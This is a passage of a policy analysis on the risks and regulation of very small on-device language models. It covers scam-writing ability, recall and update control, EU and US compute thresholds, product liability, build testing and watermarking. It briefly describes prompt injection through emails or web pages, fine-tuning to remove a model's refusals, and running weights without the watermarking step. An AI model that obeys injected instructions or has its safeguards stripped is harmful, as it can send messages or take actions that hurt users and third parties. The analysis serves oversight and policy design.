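
Under this formula, a model ten times larger gains only 2.9 points, but a model 100 times smaller loses 5.8 points, as much as the average effect.

The smaller models were less persuasive because they failed at basic parts of the task, not because they lacked rhetorical skill. The researchers scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being readable, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect on persuasion. The 70-million-parameter model often wrote incoherent text.

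These models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's very small models follow instructions much better, and some can probably write a coherent 200-word message, which would put them near the point where further size adds little. Specialized training may also help. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2-billion-parameter model that was trained to maximize engagement and beat Llama 3.1 70B at writing posts that spread through a social network.

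The harm a model can do also depends on how readily it complies with harmful requests. The models Wang and colleagues tested gave harmful answers at least half the time, averaged over all attacks, in six categories, including fraud. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers told five models to write scam emails based on a target's public posts, and to abstain if they could not make an email convincing. The open-weight models, from the Gemma and Llama families, wrote the most emails, while Google's Gemini abstained most often. This result is about open-weight models in general and doesn't show what a very small one can do.

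Solaiman and colleagues point out that a locally run model has no usage limits, while the cost of generating a lot of text on someone else's servers can deter malicious users. This applies equally to a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop. A very small model writes faster on the same hardware, but that helps a scammer only if writing speed is what limits them. Getting accounts and phone numbers to send from is probably harder. Very small models may be able to write bulk messages, but larger free models do it better, so the low-stakes view holds fairly well for this use.

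### Assistants that act in other apps

Ordinary mistakes can do harm once a model can send messages or delete files. If each action succeeds 90% of the time, roughly FunctionGemma's rate after fine-tuning, a task that needs three actions succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³). An alarm set for the wrong time is a nuisance, but a private message sent to the wrong person can't always be undone.

An attacker can also cause harm through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the assistant reads. Willison wrote in March 2025 that this was still an unsolved problem for personal assistants. Wang and colleagues left tool use out of their tests, so their attack success rates don't cover these attacks.

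How much harm a very small model can do depends mostly on what it is permitted to do. A developer can let the model set timers freely but require the user to confirm before it sends or deletes anything or makes a payment. This limits the damage even if every attempt to manipulate the model succeeds. It makes the model less convenient to use but doesn't reduce its capabilities.

### How long the low-stakes view will hold

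Models of a given size keep getting better. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates that the best models' ability per parameter doubles about every 3.3 months. If the trend continued, then after t months a new model would match an older one of

size × 2^(t/3.3)

By extrapolation, a 270-million-parameter model released a year from now would match a current model with about 3.4 billion parameters. One released in two years would match a current model with about 42 billion, which is already hard to believe. The estimate also comes from only five benchmarks.

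Factual knowledge doesn't seem to follow the doubling trend. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 questions about facts, from well known to very obscure, that a model can't work out by reasoning. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% range −0.04 to 0.33), compared with the 1.29 points expected under the doubling trend. Over two years, accuracy would rise by about 3 points instead of 31, and the true gain could be zero.

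This fits the earlier estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Better training can teach a very small model to write and reason well, but the model is still too small to store an encyclopedia's worth of facts. So very small models should soon get better at writing scams and operating apps, while the specialist knowledge they can offer an attacker should grow slowly. Their medical advice should improve where errors come from poor reasoning, but remain unreliable where the model lacks the facts.

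A model could weaken this limit by looking up those facts in stored documents, but small models currently use such documents poorly. When Ren gave Gemma 4 E4B passages from medical guidelines, the share of key facts in its answers fell from 33% to 28%, and the rate of harmful answers stayed at about 16%. A model that used documents well would be more useful to a midwife, and also to an attacker who already had the right documents.

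The models that an attacker could use instead are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card match the most advanced models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be somewhat longer. As long as such models are free to download, a very small one will add little to what an attacker can do, however much it improves. But their availability does not protect a user who gets a wrong dose from the only assistant on a cheap phone.

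## Who can control a model once it is on the device

If an assistant on a phone tells people the wrong dose of a medicine, someone has to notice the error, correct the model and get the corrected version onto the phone. Whether anyone can do this depends on how the model got onto the device. Google can replace Gemini Nano on any phone that still receives updates, but not a copy of Gemma 3 270M, also made by Google, that someone has saved to a laptop.

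### Models that come with the phone

On Android, a system service called AICore downloads, updates and runs Gemini Nano. Apps send requests to the service and never hold the model's weights. Google can therefore swap in a better model or put a filter in front of it without app makers' help. Apple has similar control over its own on-device model and used it to withdraw the faulty notification summaries for news apps.

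A withdrawal takes time to reach everyone. Suppose half of the phones that still have a faulty model install the update each week. After four weeks, 6.25% (0.5⁴) would still have the old version, or almost 9 million of the 140 million devices with Gemini Nano. Phones that no longer get updates may keep it permanently.

Vendor control also has a drawback for users, because an update can change how often the assistant refuses, and users usually can't go back to the version they preferred. Solaiman and colleagues list permanent access to the same version as a benefit of running one's own copy.

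### Google's enclave

An enclave is a part of a device that the hardware keeps separate from the rest. In October, Ang and Jiang (2026) announced Google's version, AISeal, in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. AISeal is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the phone, and a small program that runs beneath Android isolates it. Google designed it to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over all of Android.

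An assistant inside the enclave could search the user's messages and calendar, have a model summarize the day, and pass only the summary to the rest of the phone. Running models in the enclave still depends on a future connection to AICore.

Ang and Jiang call the enclave "centrally managed", and whoever manages it can presumably decide which models and agents may run there. A phone maker could use that power to keep poorly tested models away from the data inside. But the enclave does not make conversations easier to monitor, because its outbound controls exist to keep personal data in, and a log of conversations is personal data. The enclave has no effect on a model that the phone's owner runs in an ordinary app.

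### What a vendor can learn without reading messages

A vendor that has promised to leave messages on the phone can still collect totals. One method, randomized response, comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each phone reports whether its safety filter raised an alarm that day, but at random it gives the opposite answer a quarter of the time. No single report proves anything about the phone's owner. If the true share of phones with an alarm is p, the share that reports one is

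0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

so the vendor can work back to p. With reports from 1 million phones, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% after an update would be obvious.

A dangerous error on 1 phone in 10,000 would be too rare to distinguish from noise, so the vendor needs users to report it. Google Play requires chatbot apps to let people report offensive replies without leaving the app, but a parent has no reason to report a dose they don't realize is wrong.

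### Downloaded weights

To get Gemma 3 270M from Hugging Face, a user logs in and accepts Google's license, and the site grants access immediately. In August 2026, Google's *gemma-3-270m* page showed about 1.38 million downloads in the previous month. The number of users could be higher or lower, because one download can serve many people and automated systems also download models.

Google has no central record of what happens to the model once it is on a device, which makes misuse much harder to trace, as Wang and colleagues point out. The license reserves Google's right to restrict use, remotely or otherwise, but Google has no technical way to do so on a computer that never contacts it. Google could delete the model's page, but other people's copies would remain, such as the 241 MB build from the software company LM Studio that Willison tried first.

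Anyone can also retrain the weights and publish the result. Researchers have fine-tuned small models to remove their refusals, and the finished file may look like the original. One Hugging Face user's model, based on Gemma 3 270M, still carries the original *Gemma 3 model card*, which names Google DeepMind as the author. Someone who downloads the model could easily think Google had tested it.

The same lack of control makes open weights valuable to researchers. Repeating a safety test requires the exact version of the model that was first tested, which a vendor's automatic update can replace. Many of the training and quantization experiments described above required access to the weights. Users with sensitive information also benefit, since they can run the model offline and don't have to trust anyone's promise about logs.

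Most people will probably use an open-weight model through an app, which gives the app maker some of the control that a phone vendor has.

| | Built into the phone | Open-weight model in an app | Downloaded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Totals, if the vendor collects them | Totals, if the app maker collects them | None |
| Incident reports | To the vendor | To the app maker or the app store | Only if the user contacts the developer |
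| Updates | Automatic on supported phones | With a new version of the app | Only if the user downloads one |
| Recall | The vendor can switch the model off | The store can remove the app and sometimes disable installed copies | Not possible |
| Retraining | Difficult, because apps don't get the weights | Anyone can retrain the public weights, but this doesn't change the app | Anyone can do it |

The last column is the only case in which nobody can control the model once it is on the device. Even there, the developer has full control until release, which is a good reason to do the safety training and testing before then.

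### Counting training compute

Several laws decide which models to regulate by the amount of computation used in training. For an ordinary language model, a standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the weights.

Google's model card gives 6 trillion training tokens for Gemma 3 270M. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives 36 trillion for every model in the series, including the smallest. The estimates are therefore

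Gemma 3 270M: 6 × 270 million × 6 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²¹

Qwen3-0.6B: 6 × 600 million × 36 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

Without the 170 million parameters in its lookup table, Gemma's figure would be only 3.6 × 10²¹, but the legal result would be the same.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ training operations, for models that can generate language, images or video. The Commission chose this figure as typical for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on a large amount of text. One of its worked examples is an unnamed model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same size and amount of training data as Qwen3-0.6B.

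The next table applies the formula to several models. The one with 3.8 billion parameters is another of the Commission's unnamed examples.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 12% |
| LFM2.5-230M | 19 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 26% |
| Unnamed, 3.8 billion parameters | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 75% |
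| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | 96% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 130% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23 times |

Qwen3-0.6B is above the threshold, while two models with more than six times as many parameters are below it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and lowering Qwen3-0.6B's estimate of 1.3 × 10²³ by 30% would put it just under the threshold.

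The Commission first proposed a limit of 10²² in April 2025, which would have covered LFM2.5-230M, while Gemma 3 270M would have fallen 3% below it. It raised the limit to 10²³ because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and nonprofits that had trained them only for research. The rule still applies to many developers. Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that limit and 126 more that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

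The threshold is also only an indication. A model above it is exempt if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

Distillation makes compute a weaker guide to what a small model can do. Alibaba used larger Qwen3 models to train smaller ones, but the guidelines don't add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Two very small models could therefore have the same official compute figure even if one learned from a far better teacher.

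### What the thresholds require

Crossing the EU's threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations of training compute doesn't oblige a developer to make a model refuse anything. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties, which include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A model released under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two. Alibaba released Qwen3-0.6B under such a license, so it would mainly need to provide the copyright policy and the summary. It has until August 2027 to comply because the model was already available when the rules began to apply in August 2025.

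The EU AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1,000 times the compute used to train Gemma 3 270M, although the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as some medical devices, apply whatever the model's size.

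American thresholds are higher still. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 270-million-parameter model would need about 62,000 trillion training tokens to reach that, about 10,000 times as many as Google used. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The Senate's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act also uses 10²⁶, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the bill treats an open-source release as deployment.

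California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers, so they wouldn't apply to an app maker or someone who quantized the model, even if the model were large enough.

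Legal duties also depend on company size. The heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act's July text apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A federal draft from June 2026 would exclude developers with $50 million or less in revenue altogether, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These limits make sense for the harms that the laws target. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and very small models add little to that risk. Compute is also easy to estimate before release, and a high threshold spares researchers and small companies the paperwork. But compute is a poor guide to the risk of bad medical advice, which may be greater in a smaller model. Rules for that kind of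 harm have to be based on what the product does and who uses it.

### Who answers for harm in Europe

Suppose a company sells a health app in Germany. The app contains a 4-bit version of an American developer's open-weight model, made by a volunteer, and the app tells a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of a medicine.

The AI Act gives the volunteer almost no duties. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the same rule applied to Gemma 3 270M, the limit would be about 2 trillion tokens of further training. Simple rounding of the weights involves no training, and fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each uses 3 million tokens. Researchers have drastically changed models' refusal behavior with fine-tuning runs of about that size.

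The European Commission defends this limit as a way to let companies adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. It expects few modifiers to exceed it at present. The limit's weakness is that removing every refusal from a model can take less computation than training it to write better recipes.

The app maker has clearer duties. It may be the provider of an AI system, with obligations that depend on the app's purpose. It can also become the provider of the model if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU and the app maker ships the model there anyway.

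Who compensates the family is a separate question, which falls mainly under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

The app maker is the obvious defendant, because it is the manufacturer of the finished product. The model's developer may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. This exemption should protect the volunteer, but it is less clear that it protects a large company that gives away weights partly to attract business. A company that sold substantially modified models could itself count as a manufacturer.

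The phone maker is probably not liable for an app that the parent chose to install. If the faulty model came with the phone, the phone maker would count as the manufacturer. It could not escape liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale if the fault was caused by its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The Directive therefore puts more responsibility on companies that keep control of their models. This seems fair, since those companies can fix the models. It could also encourage a company to give up control by releasing the weights, although a commercial developer would still be liable for defects that existed at release.

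The Directive has two other gaps that matter for on-device models. It covers injury, recognized psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but not money lost to a scam. It also doesn't treat information itself as a product, and courts have yet to settle how that applies to a wrong dose. The app maker could argue that the dose is information, like a misprint in a book, while the family would argue that a program sold to answer health questions is defective if it answers them dangerously.

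The family may also struggle to prove what the app told them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but an app designed for privacy may have kept no record. A log that stays on the phone and that only the owner can release would provide evidence without letting the company read anything on its own. The log would create a risk for someone who shares a phone with an abusive partner, so the owner should be able to turn it off.

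### Who answers for harm in the United States

American consumer protection law has no compute threshold. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

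In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission charged DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", with failing to test whether its service performed like a human lawyer. An app maker that promises a "child-safe" assistant could face a similar charge if it relied on tests of the original 16-bit model and never tested the 4-bit version it ships.

A developer that describes its model's tests accurately is less exposed to claims that it misled anyone. In its model card for Gemma 3, Google says that its safety evaluations used only English prompts and tells developers to add safeguards suited to their own products. An app maker that ignores this in a Spanish-language app can hardly claim that Google misled it. A phone maker is responsible for what it says about its own built-in assistant. The volunteer is the hardest of the four to hold responsible, because they sell nothing and may make no promises.

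Section 5 doesn't let injured people sue, so they have to rely on state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot's design to go ahead. That chatbot ran on servers, but the same reasoning could apply to an app that runs a model on the phone.

Congress may give the federal government power to control AI models, though not very small ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills on advanced AI that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

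### Testing every released build

Since builds can differ in how often they refuse, the most direct remedy is to test the exact file that people will run. Three sets of 460 prompts each (direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful) require 1,380 replies. At 100 tokens per reply and 20 tokens a second, a phone can generate them in less than two hours. Checking a sample of the labels by hand might take a few more hours.

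The tester could publish the results with the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An app maker or store could then confirm that it had the tested version.

This is a modest expense for a company with one app, but it could mean a week of unpaid work per model for volunteers who turn each new model into 20 builds, and many would stop. Researchers also publish deliberately unsafe models to study how safety training fails. A rule for every upload would burden these people most, while someone who wanted to spread a harmful model could ignore it. A duty on companies that put a build in a consumer product would cover most ordinary users with a much smaller burden.

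### App-store rules

Apple and Google could enforce such a duty by asking for test results before they list an app. They already review apps and can remove one that turns out to be dangerous. Google's Play Protect can also disable harmful apps already on a phone.

Strict app store rules have a drawback because Google and Apple both offer built-in models that compete with the ones inside other developers' apps. The rules could push small developers to use Gemini Nano or Apple's model simply because the phone maker has already done the testing. Stores might also apply one standard to every app and block a fiction-writing app for adults because it would be unsuitable for children. Published criteria that depend on the app's purpose, with a right of appeal, would reduce both problems.

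App store rules can protect privacy if they require results on a standard set of prompts, but not if they require records of real conversations. The rules don't apply to someone who downloads a model's weights to a computer.

### Marking generated text

The AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, the program uses a secret rule to put half of the vocabulary on a "green" list, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens. For g green tokens out of T, the strength of the evidence is

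z = (g − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

If 60% of the tokens are green, a 200-token message has a z-score of 2.8, which ordinary text would reach about once in 400 times. A 25-token scam message with the same share of green tokens has a z-score of only 1.0, which ordinary text reaches about one time in six. A platform that scanned millions of short messages would get far too many false alarms.

The program that runs the model usually adds the mark showing that a machine wrote the text, so anyone who has the weights can run them in a program that doesn't add it. Marking could still help with longer texts from ordinary apps, whose users aren't trying to hide anything. It reduces privacy if the mark also identifies the device or its owner.

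### Phones that run only approved models

A government could go further and require phones to run only models that an approved body has signed. This would stop most people from using a retrained model on their phones, and an enclave like Google's might make the rule easier to enforce.

Requiring approval would also prevent a doctor from running a specialist model that nobody had paid to certify, and a student from testing a new training method on a phone. Whoever approved the models could block one for political or commercial reasons. People who wanted an unapproved model could still use a laptop, which can run larger and more capable ones. For models below 1 billion parameters, these are serious drawbacks for a small reduction in misuse. Approval also wouldn't improve a model's medical knowledge, so the parent with the health app would still depend on how well its maker had tested it.
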